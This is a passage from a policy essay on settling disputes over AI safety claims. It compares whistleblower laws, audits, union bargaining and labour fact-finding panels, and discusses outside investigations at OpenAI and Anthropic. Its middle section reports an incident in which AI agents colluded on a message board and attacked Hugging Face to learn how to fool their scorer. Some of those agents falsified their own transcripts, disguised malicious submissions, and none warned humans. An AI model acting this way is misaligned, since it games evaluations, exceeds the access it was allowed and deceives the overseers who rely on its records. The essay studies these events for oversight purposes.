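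Companies have since set up some of these routes. In September 2024 OpenAI said that a safety committee of its board, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. This is more power than any fact-finding panel has. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 let staff anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to a designated officer. In both cases the people who judge the complaint work for the company or sit on its board, and the complainant has no right to see management's answer.

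Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. Certain employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and what it has done. Officers and directors must see the reports and responses at least once a quarter. Employees can also go to the state's attorney general or federal authorities, and the law forbids retaliation.

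SB 53's protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The GPT-4o testers' doubts about tone would have fallen far short of that threshold.

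Federal protection for employees is a patchwork of older laws. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects people at publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders. It covers Google's staff, and since Anthropic's stock market listing it should cover Anthropic's too. But to be protected, an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous would have to connect the danger to something the company told investors. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would directly protect reports about dangers to public safety.

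European Union rules protect more people but cover fewer kinds of concern. The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to breaches of the act. The directive protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. Whoever receives a report must normally give feedback within three months, and a whistleblower who gets no proper response can go public without losing protection. However, the report must concern a breach of the law, so staff who are worried about a system that complies with the AI Act may not be covered.

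### Outside auditors

An audit can find problems that no employee has noticed or dared to report. Illinois's SB 315 provides for an annual audit of AI developers. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have also agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026.

Researchers have proposed more demanding versions. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, calls for outsiders to verify developers' safety and security claims and compare developers' practices with relevant standards. These auditors would have secure access to non-public information. The paper sets out four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks that could detect a company trying to deceive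 the auditors.

An audit of this kind, like an embedded assessment, would usually start from a standard or the developer's own claims, not from an objection by someone who thinks the company misread the evidence.

| Route | Who starts it | What it examines | Does each side hear and answer the other? | Who sees the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal report under SB 53 | An employee who works on safety risks | A catastrophic danger or a breach of the law | No, the company investigates | The employee, officers and directors |
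| Report to an EU authority | Someone who learned of a breach through work | Whether the developer broke the law | Not necessarily | The person who reported gets feedback |
| Outside audit | A legal timetable or a contract | The developer's practices and claims | Not usually, though auditors may interview staff | Depends on the law or the contract |
| Embedded assessment | The developer and the evaluators | Agreed safety claims | Not usually, though evaluators may interview staff | Often the public, after redactions |
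| Fact-finding panel (proposed) | Dissenting staff | One disputed safety claim | Yes | Both sides, then the public |

### What would be new about a panel?

In principle, a panel would give staff a hearing on one disputed question and a public answer by a deadline. Several parts of this already exist. An employee can start an inquiry under SB 53 or the EU directive, and the directive sets a time limit for feedback, although that feedback may describe only what the authority plans to do. Evaluators such as METR publish findings about particular safety claims.

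None of these routes guarantees staff the right to answer the other side. Suppose an engineer reports that a test understated what a model could do because the testers had not removed its refusals. Under an internal procedure, the company might investigate and tell her that the testers did remove them. At a hearing, she could ask when they did so, learn that it was only for a later run, and point out that the published score came from the earlier one. An auditor or a company lawyer might not know to ask about the timing.

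A public answer would also be harder to suppress than a private one. An SB 53 report can reach the directors every quarter without anyone outside the company learning of it. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymous, aggregated yearly summary, but only of the reports that reach the state. Readers could learn that AI staff had raised a number of concerns without learning whether any were right.

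The drawback of a panel is that it would offer staff less anonymity than a whistleblower channel. A hearing works best when the person who ran the test can answer questions about it, and on a small team, management could probably identify the complainant from the question alone. All the insiders in Mills' report spoke anonymously, and some of them might prefer an anonymous channel to a public one even if it were weaker. The nurses' procedure in Ontario reduces this problem because the union brings the complaint on behalf of a whole ward.

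A panel would also investigate only when somebody had objected. In the GPT-4o case, the people who sensed a problem could not say what it was, and in other cases nobody may sense anything. Regular audits are better at finding such problems. A panel would still be of some use to an AI developer with good auditors, since auditors can misjudge evidence too, but a developer that could afford only one of the two should probably choose the audit.

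Management could fairly object that a board committee might hold the same hearing for less money and have the power to act on the result. A board can invite a dissenting engineer to question the head of testing. But the directors may already have approved the disputed release, and the NRC's procedure had the same weakness in Peck's case.

### Could American staff bargain for a panel?

Companies could set up panels voluntarily. If they refused, staff might try to win them through a union, as Ontario's nurses did. US law gives unions a right to negotiate about some subjects, but employers can refuse to discuss others.

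The National Labor Relations Act requires private employers to bargain over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment," which lawyers call mandatory subjects. Either side may raise other lawful topics, called permissive subjects, but the other side can decline to discuss them. The Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Borg-Warner* (1958) that a party may not hold up a contract by insisting on a permissive subject. If a safety panel counted as permissive, a union would therefore break the law by refusing to sign a pay deal until the company agreed to one.

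The leading case on business decisions suggests that AI developers would often not have to bargain with staff over deploying a model. In *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981), a cleaning company ended its contract with a nursing home and dismissed the employees who worked there. The Supreme Court ruled that the company had to bargain over the effects of the decision, but not over the decision itself. For decisions like this one, which cost people their jobs but are made for reasons of profitability, the Court said it would require bargaining only if the benefit to labour relations outweighed the burden on the business. It put choices about "product type and design" in a separate group that affects employment only indirectly. The decision to deploy an AI model looks like a choice of that kind.

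A union could still argue that management would remain free to deploy because a panel would only make recommendations. That argument addresses part of the court's concern about burdens on the business, but it does not make customer safety a condition of employment, as a lawyer for the company would point out.

The union would have a stronger case if it started with employees' own working conditions. Employers must bargain over workload, staffing, discipline and safety at work. A union could therefore demand enough time and people to complete safety tests, protection from punishment for recording a dissent, and a neutral hearing for any employee who says the company has broken either promise. The hearing would resemble Ontario's, where a complaint about workload is also a complaint about patient safety. At an AI developer, a panel on testers' workload could find that they had four days for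 work that needed three weeks. The panel would have no obvious authority to say whether the model was dangerous, but readers could draw their own conclusions from its report.

Some of the people who know most about a model might be unable to take part. The act doesn't protect supervisors, and courts have also excluded managers who help set company policy. A senior researcher who runs a team and advises on releases could fall into either group.

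### Speaking up about the product

American labour law also protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union. This helps AI staff who complain about their own working conditions, but it is much less reliable when they warn the public about the company's products.

In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of technicians at a North Carolina television station. During a contract dispute, they had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of the station's programmes without mentioning the dispute. The court treated this as disloyalty. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board went further in *Waters of Orchard Park*, a case about two nursing home employees who had called a state hotline to report excessive heat in the building. The board held that the National Labor Relations Act did not protect the call, because the employees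 had made it for the residents' sake and not to improve their own working conditions.

Connecting the two concerns does not always help. Workers at a chain of sandwich shops in Minneapolis campaigned for paid sick leave with posters suggesting that customers might be eating food made by sick employees, and the company fired six of them. The labour board sided with the workers, but a federal appeals court ruled in *MikLin Enterprises v. NLRB* (2017) that the posters disparaged the product too much to deserve protection, even though the workers were plainly asking for better conditions.

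If an AI researcher told a newspaper that her employer's model was unsafe, the employer could object both that she was speaking for the public, not for her colleagues, and that she had disparaged its main product. Whistleblower laws might protect her instead, if her warning met their definitions. If the employer had agreed in advance to let staff make such accusations before a panel, a researcher who testified there would have a contractual defence against a charge of disloyalty.

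### The limits of union recognition in Britain

British law sets a different limit on what an employer can be forced to bargain over. A union normally first asks the employer for voluntary recognition. If the employer refuses, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can force recognition if the union shows enough support. *Schedule A1* of the 1992 trade union act defines the bargaining that follows as negotiations "relating to pay, hours and holidays." The government's *Statutory recognition guidance on Part I of Schedule A1* describes the committee's power in the same terms.

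The two sides can agree to discuss more. The wider definition of collective bargaining elsewhere in the act includes physical working conditions, discipline, the allocation of work, and procedures for negotiating about any of these. A right to refuse certain projects might fit under the allocation of work. A panel on whether a product endangers the public is harder to fit under any of these topics, although an employer could still agree to one.

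The Court of Appeal's *British Airline Pilots Association v Jet2.Com Ltd* (2017) shows how much the narrow definition leaves open to argument. Jet2, a low-cost airline, was forced to recognise its pilots' union in 2010. The union later proposed a detailed agreement on rosters, which a joint committee of managers and union representatives would monitor. Jet2 refused to negotiate most of it, arguing that "pay, hours and holidays" covered only proposals that would give individual pilots rights under their contracts. The High Court agreed in 2015.

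On appeal, Lord Justice Underhill found nothing in the phrase to support such a narrow reading. He wrote that a union might reasonably want an agreement about procedures even if no individual worker could enforce it. This suggests that compulsory bargaining can cover a joint committee or a hearing. But the procedure must still relate to pay, hours or holidays, so a panel on whether testers work excessive hours before a launch might qualify, while one on whether the model can help someone build a weapon would not.

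Such arguments can also take years. Jet2 had to recognise the union more than six years before the Court of Appeal ruled on what the two sides had to talk about.

### The union talks at Google DeepMind

DeepMind's London staff are now testing these rules. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union at the company voted by 98% to seek recognition jointly with another union, Unite. Only people who had already joined the union voted, so the result is little evidence of what the rest of the staff think. The Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) traces the campaign to the company's decision in 2025 to drop its commitments not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. The staff wanted a right to refuse projects on moral grounds and an independent body to oversee ethics.

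Like a fact-finding panel, that oversight body would add an independent judgment to a decision that management now makes alone. The union did not say in its announcement whether the body's conclusions would bind the company, or whether an employee could bring a case to it. A standing body might also review projects that nobody had challenged, which a panel would not do.

Management declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered to meet them through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service. This opened a 20-working-day period for talks, which the two sides could agree to extend, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). If the talks failed, the unions could go to the Central Arbitration Committee.

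The unions formally asked to bargain about pay, hours and holiday, although other issues started the campaign. They had little choice, because the committee can't order an employer to bargain over anything else. In AFP's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, a DeepMind spokesperson said the company had declined a request "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday." Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, which collects signatures to show the committee that most workers support recognition, names the same three subjects.

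By December the staff were preparing to vote on whether a union should represent about 1,200 people in the London office. Employees told Steinhorn that DeepMind was arguing they could negotiate over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts and technologies they work on. Her account comes from union supporters and a former colleague who shares their aims, and it may not give the company's full position. But the argument is largely right about what the law requires employers to negotiate over.

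The supporters are relying on pressure from staff and publicity rather than on the law. DeepMind would struggle to replace its researchers, and the people Steinhorn interviewed said that the company worries a lot about losing them. They also thought that the bad publicity over Liguori's resignation had made management more cautious. Liguori raised the possibility of a strike, since AI systems need people to maintain them, but said that the staff were not close to one.

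A strike over safety would also carry legal risk. British law protects a union from being sued over a strike only if the dispute is wholly or mainly about matters such as working conditions, discipline or the allocation of work. A refusal to work on a particular military project might meet that test, but a strike to make the company withdraw a model from public use might not. If it didn't, staff would lack the pressure that helped the Long Island unions.

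Few AI workers elsewhere are as close to having a union. Steinhorn cites official figures showing that 3.7% of people in computer and mathematical jobs in the United States belong to one. She also gives a second-hand account from a DeepMind employee, who said that some people at Anthropic were becoming more open to unionising, partly because of worries about how the company concentrates power. Recruiting may become easier in Britain, where a new law gives unions a right to enter workplaces. Google has agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

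If the London staff vote yes, DeepMind will have to negotiate with them about pay, hours and holidays. The staff would have to persuade the company to also put a safety panel on the agenda.

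## What have outside investigators been able to establish inside AI developers?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both let outsiders examine internal records without a union having to bargain for access. The most detailed investigation so far followed an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, while the company was testing its models' hacking skills. OpenAI was running the models as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. But about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

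OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine how the agents had behaved. The result was METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Like a labour panel, the investigators came from outside, gathered evidence and published non-binding findings.

### The terms at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood carried out the investigation. They planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six, over three visits. They took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000, to analyse the evidence. A panel that had to pay for its own analysis would need a budget much larger than a labour arbitrator's fee.

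OpenAI set the dates the investigation could cover, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides then agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what happened in what order, how the agents reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour.

Six of the questions resembled ones in METR's outline of how outsiders could investigate such incidents, published on 28 July, the day before the agreement. OpenAI asked for the seventh. It was a fair question, although a company might like it because the answer could shift some of the blame to the test's designers. The designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the test's tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and the investigators concluded that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

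The agreement excluded questions about whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had gone, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. Dissenting staff would probably have cared most about these questions. The company under investigation had to agree to every question, whereas in New York City a separate board decided what a panel could consider.

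The investigators were free to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The investigators could also say whether the redactions mattered, and they wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Their private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. Readers can't check those paraphrases against the originals and have to trust the three investigators.

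### How a caveat produced more evidence

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They started the first visit with part of the message board and about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. When they asked for more, OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and the full message board, but the full board arrived late on the last day. Their first draft, on 1 August, therefore warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

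OpenAI invited the investigators back. Before returning, they proposed a much broader set of data but offered to work with what they had as long as they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted that offer, saying that assembling everything would take substantial extra time.

On the second visit, the investigators measured the gaps in their evidence by picking 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent. Most of the relevant agents were evidently missing from the transcripts, and the next draft included this as a limitation.

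OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then invited the investigators back again and gave them nearly 1,200 more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. OpenAI had found the new transcripts with a simple search that the investigators could inspect. When the investigators repeated their test, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that had produced them, and nearly all of the rest to a particular agent.

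The extra evidence changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. A report based on the first two days would have missed this, even though OpenAI had been helpful throughout.

A labour panel that suspects a gap in the evidence can often issue a subpoena. These investigators could, in effect, only threaten to state in their published report how much they had not seen. The threat probably worked because OpenAI wanted the report to be credible. A company that cared less about credibility could have accepted that caveat, as OpenAI initially did.

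The exercise took four weeks from agreement to publication, while the NRC took 302 days to decide on Michael Peck's dissent. Four weeks is fast enough to be useful while a company is still running the model.

### What the investigators found out

According to METR, the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that the agents could fool it. Media accounts had commonly described it as an attempt to steal the answers to the test, which the investigators concluded was mostly wrong. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers, but they mistakenly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them.

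A finding like this can affect what a company does next. If agents attack other computers to get answers, storing the answers more securely may help. If they do it to deceive the grader, the company also has to worry about its grading and every other test that relies on a similar grader.

The investigators also looked for agents that had tried to deceive people, and found few. In the strongest examples, agents wrote harmless-looking descriptions for malicious submissions to Hugging Face. When the investigators searched for agents that had tried to warn a human about what was going on, they found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it. This should worry anyone whose safety claim assumes that AI agents will report each other's misconduct.

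These are findings of fact in the sense used in labour disputes. The investigators who made them could read an agent's reasoning and understand what it was trying to do, which a professional arbitrator would have found difficult.

### Why the evidence was hard to trust

The final set of transcripts still had gaps. The investigators estimated that it captured a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board, and some agents had also communicated elsewhere.

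A more unusual problem was that in at least 96 transcripts, more than 7% of the total, an agent had made the record show a false result for a command. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious experiment. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but a successful forgery would be hard to detect. A panel in a pay dispute may also receive doctored accounts, but the thing it is investigating does not normally write them.

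Many transcripts were also far too long to read in the time available, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were hard to follow. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators ran twelve searches for particular kinds of behaviour across all the transcripts, but did not have time to read much of the analysis from three of them.

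The analysing agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, though it accounted for only about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed. Using another company's model would have reduced this worry, if OpenAI had been willing to let one read its transcripts.

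METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and the three investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They wrote that this pressure affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their substantive conclusions. They also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on their drafts.

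Labour fact finders may feel similar pressure, since they want to be chosen again. But METR had only one side to satisfy, whereas in labour disputes where both sides can strike names from a list, a fact finder who favours the employer risks losing the union's approval.

### What OpenAI's own report added

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August. It drew on the investigators' work, but they did not see it before publication, and their agreement did not cover checking its claims. OpenAI's report is the shorter of the two but covers more of what happened. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, put it at 37 pages and the investigators' at 91.

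| Subject | METR and Redwood | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Almost entirely 7–13 July | May to late July |
| Why agents attacked Hugging Face | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked | To find material and solutions relevant to their tasks |
| Warnings before the attack | Outside the agreed questions | An alert on 27 June and another on 5 July |
| Safeguards and repairs | Outside the agreed questions | An account of what failed and a plan of action |

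The two explanations of the attack overlap. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary for Redwood's website, lists wanting solutions to specific tasks among the agents' less common reasons. But OpenAI's explanation makes the attack sound more like ordinary cheating, and without the outside report, readers would have had little reason to question that explanation.

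The only available account of the warnings before the attack comes from OpenAI. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity on the company's research network. They traced it to agents taking the hacking test and found that the agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made some repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, the day before the events that led to the attack began.

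OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents had not understood the significance of the agents' messages at that point. It conceded that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to a faster response.

A safety panel would want to know much more about 27 June, including whether anyone argued for stopping the test, what the on-call staff knew about the message board, and whom they told. OpenAI had opened the period that included that date to the investigators, but none of the seven questions covered the company's response. The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but could have asked about the company's response only by going beyond what they had agreed to examine.

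The agreement's limits on scope also kept the investigators from pursuing a possible explanation. One researcher told them that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might account for how readily the agents joined in. OpenAI's report adds that the main model involved had been in training while agents were already using an earlier message board, so it had some opportunity to learn the habit. No outsider has published a check of that account.

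Neither report gives the full instructions. Forlini noticed that OpenAI had left out the exact prompt it gave the agents. The investigators wrote that the prompt required the agents to attack the target only through one specified weakness, and that they would fail if they used another approach. This description is enough to show that the agents were not following orders when they attacked Hugging Face, but another researcher could not use it to repeat the test exactly.

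### Was this a good precedent?

METR argued that the exercise set "an excellent precedent" for investigating incidents of this kind, and Greenblatt repeated the phrase. They had good reason to praise it, since OpenAI let them investigate while it was still working out what had happened. It also shared more than a thousand transcripts that it attested were unredacted, and when asked, it raised the limit on how quickly they could analyse the transcripts by a factor of ten. Its researchers made time for them in a busy period. No law appears to have required any of this, and a company that expects only criticism in return may not cooperate again.

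One objection is that OpenAI got the benefit of an independent investigation while controlling much of what makes an investigation independent. It chose whom to invite, set the dates, could veto the questions and could redact the text. The investigators can examine the next incident only if OpenAI lets them. On this view, the public should give the company little credit for the result, however well the three investigators did their work.

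Both arguments are partly right. The findings on the agents' behaviour deserve a good deal of trust, because the investigators measured how complete their evidence was, published the figures and contradicted the popular account of the motive. But their report is not evidence that OpenAI responded well to the early warnings or has since fixed the problem, because they didn't examine either claim.

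### Reviews at Anthropic

METR has also worked inside Anthropic. METR (2026) reported that one of its staff, David Rein, spent three weeks in March 2026 trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its own AI agents. Anthropic gave him substantial access and made staff available for questions. He found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic had fixed by the time METR published. None severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report on its Claude Opus 4.6 model.

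This was closer to testing a safety claim than the OpenAI investigation was, because Anthropic had already put its claims in writing and Rein could look for ways they were false. But one person tested only some of the systems, so the test supports the claims without proving them.

A later review led to a public disagreement. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report partly about the risks of AI automating its research. METR's staff read a private version and extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

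METR answered its two questions separately, which let it agree with the company on one and doubt it on the other. The NRC's appeal decision in Peck's case had blurred a similar distinction, between immediate danger and compliance with the licence. A panel should keep such questions separate, as METR did.

The companion assessment, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, was harder for outsiders to evaluate because it was heavily redacted. Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. The concern is legitimate and will come up in almost any dispute about the most capable models. METR was still able to publish its overall conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much evidence they are missing, but they can't tell whether they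 would have reached the same conclusions.

### Have the promised evaluators arrived?

These were all limited engagements. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, called the access permanent. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei gave the Hugging Face attack as one of his two main reasons for wanting AI companies to slow down.

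Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Both companies have since started acting on their pledges, but on different terms.

Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, the team has roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company encourages staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto publication. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are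 built, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

These terms are better than the ones at OpenAI in August. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment of its research, published three weeks after the announcement, though that assessment may have begun under an earlier agreement. The narrower categories may make little difference, because details of how models are built could cover a lot of what matters in a dispute about capabilities. The next assessment should show whether they do.

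Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and is in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has pointed out that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

OpenAI moved more slowly. Later in September it published principles for outside assessors, which include giving a company time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could use, but less sense for a finding that the company ignored its own staff, because no repair can undo that.

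On 16 November OpenAI announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and talking to employees. Transluce described its part in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation, and they plan to report to the public as well as to the company. Because the project takes six weeks, it could not have produced its results by early December.

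Many safety researchers told NPR that the pilot falls far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to run the pilot voluntarily, but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He noticed that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in September, and did not mention the pledge. The company might still expand access after the pilot.

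Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison omits an important difference, since bank supervisors have legal authority and METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Amodei wants governments to change this, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

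### How this compares with a labour panel

The investigation at OpenAI had some of the main features of labour fact-finding, but it lacked the ones that come from having two sides.

| Feature | Typical labour panel | Investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of members | Both sides have a say | OpenAI invited them |
| Opposing parties | Employer and union | None |
| Hearing | Each side presents its case and hears the other's | None, but investigators interviewed nine researchers |
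| Access to evidence | Often backed by subpoenas | OpenAI supplied data on request |
| Findings | Written and usually public | Written and public, after redactions |
| Recommendations | Usually included | Repairs were outside the agreed questions |

The lack of an opposing party probably mattered most. Hugging Face was the obvious candidate, and the investigators used the account of the attack it published in July to confirm when the agents lost access to its systems. But neither Hugging Face nor any OpenAI employee who might have disagreed with the decision to keep the test running had a formal role. Only OpenAI had the right to comment on the drafts and object to the list of questions. A dissenting engineer with the same rights could have insisted on an eighth question, about 27 June.

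A hearing would have helped most with the question of why people kept the test running. To answer it, a panel would need to hear from the people who made the decision and from anyone who opposed it, preferably in the same room. The investigators learned how the agents behaved by reading transcripts, and cross-examination would have added little to that.

The power to compel evidence would have saved time, since the investigators needed three visits to get a nearly complete set of transcripts. But it might not have got them everything they wanted. They could not run the main model involved in the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and, by its own account, barred even its own researchers from using it. This was a sensible precaution, but it limited the investigators to studying what the model had already done. The agreement also did not cover whether the model would have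 done something worse in other circumstances, and the existing transcripts could not have settled that question.

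## Why does the model fail when the dispute is about a hidden capability?

Even a panel that could run the disputed AI model as often as it liked might not learn everything the model can do. Labour panels have long faced a different problem, secrecy. In 1945 a government panel tried to find out how much General Motors could afford to pay its workers, but the company refused to show the accounts that contained the answer.

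### General Motors keeps its books closed

The United Automobile Workers struck General Motors in November 1945, demanding a 30% raise. Walter Reuther, the union's vice-president, argued that the company could afford this without raising car prices. He challenged it to open its books to the public, according to Bunk, an American history site. Reuther said the union would accept less than 30% only to the extent that the company could not pay it without raising prices. On the union's terms, a finding about the company's finances would therefore have largely decided the raise.

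On 3 December 1945, President Truman asked Congress for power to appoint fact-finding boards in major industrial disputes (Truman, 1945), and he set one up for General Motors without waiting for the law. At a press conference on 20 December, he said that a board must be able to examine an employer's books whenever ability to pay was in question (Truman Library, 1945). The board would keep the details private, because competitors could use them, and would publish the findings based on them. But he admitted that the board could not demand the books and that only Congress could give it that power.

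General Motors walked out of the hearings on 28 December, according to Preis (1946), in *GM Profiteers Defy Investigation*, a hostile account in an American Trotskyist newspaper. *General Motors' Strike* (1945), a report from Washington in New Zealand's Evening Star, gives the company's explanation that it was "not contending that it has or has not the ability to pay". The company saw ability to pay as no reason to raise one firm's wages above the going rate.

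The board went ahead with the evidence it had. In January it recommended a raise of 19½ cents an hour, which Bunk reports it thought the company could pay without raising prices. In his summary, also published by the Truman Library (1946), Truman attributes a large part of the increase to the cost of living, because the workers had had no general raise since 1942, and the rest to shorter hours and other factors. The board could do without the books partly because it could establish living costs and hours, the basis for much of its case, from other sources. A panel reviewing an AI model's abilities would rarely have as good a substitute for the missing evidence.

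On 22 January a House committee voted 10 to 8 for a version of Truman's bill that gave the boards no power to subpoena books or witnesses, according to the Evening Star's *President's Proposals Modified* (1946). Ford and Chrysler then settled with the union for 18 and 18½ cents. Time's *Labor* reported that Reuther had stopped calling for the books and was content with his 19½ cents. The union apparently never saw the books. The strike lasted 113 days and ended with a raise of about 18 cents, according to a union history posted by MotorCities, a Michigan heritage organisation.

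### A company that pleaded poverty

Ten years later the Supreme Court gave unions part of what Reuther had wanted. Dau-Schmidt's *The Duty to Bargain in Good Faith* describes the case of the Truitt Manufacturing Company, a steel firm in Greensboro, North Carolina. In 1953 its workers' union asked for another 10 cents an hour and the company offered 2½. The company's lawyer, Dick Douglas, had warned the managers not to say they couldn't afford a raise, because he knew the National Labor Relations Board was looking for a test case. But the president, W. B. Truitt, lost patience and told the union, "If we give you that raise, we will go broke!"

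The union asked to send in an accountant to check, and the company refused. The labour board held that the refusal was a failure to bargain in good faith. An appeals court disagreed, but in *NLRB v. Truitt* (1956) the Supreme Court sided with the board, six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that an argument important enough to use in bargaining was "important enough to require some sort of proof of its accuracy." The court did not give unions a general right to inspect an employer's books. The board wanted only "reasonable proof", and the court left each case to be decided on its own facts.

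Employers soon learned to avoid the rule. Truitt's lawyers had predicted that a company which wanted privacy would never say it couldn't pay, and Douglas did just that in later negotiations. *Labor Law*, a case note in the Michigan Law Review, describes a ruling that some employers could keep their production and sales totals from a union because they had never claimed to be unable to pay. Half a century later, lawyers were still arguing about what counted as making that claim. The labour board found that a plastics company had bargained in good faith without giving its union the documents, but the Ninth Circuit (2006), a federal appeals court, decided that the company had clearly claimed it couldn't pay and owed the union the documents.

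The *Truitt* rule covers bargaining over pay and working conditions, so it would not force an AI developer to prove that a model is safe. A developer could still write the same principle into a panel's rules, so that management has to show the panel any test whose result it relies on. The developer would also find it harder than General Motors did to avoid taking a position, since AI developers usually publish safety claims when they release a model.

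Truitt's books also stayed closed, because the two sides had signed a contract before the court ruled. Decades later, one of W. B. Truitt's sons maintained that his father's claims, which an accountant could have checked, had been largely correct.

### Three ways a capability can stay hidden

Access to a developer's records may not be enough to settle a dispute about an AI model. Suppose staff suspect that a deployed model can break into well-defended computer networks, but the model failed every test in the company's safety documentation. The model may be unable to do it. But if the staff are right, there are three possible explanations for the failures.

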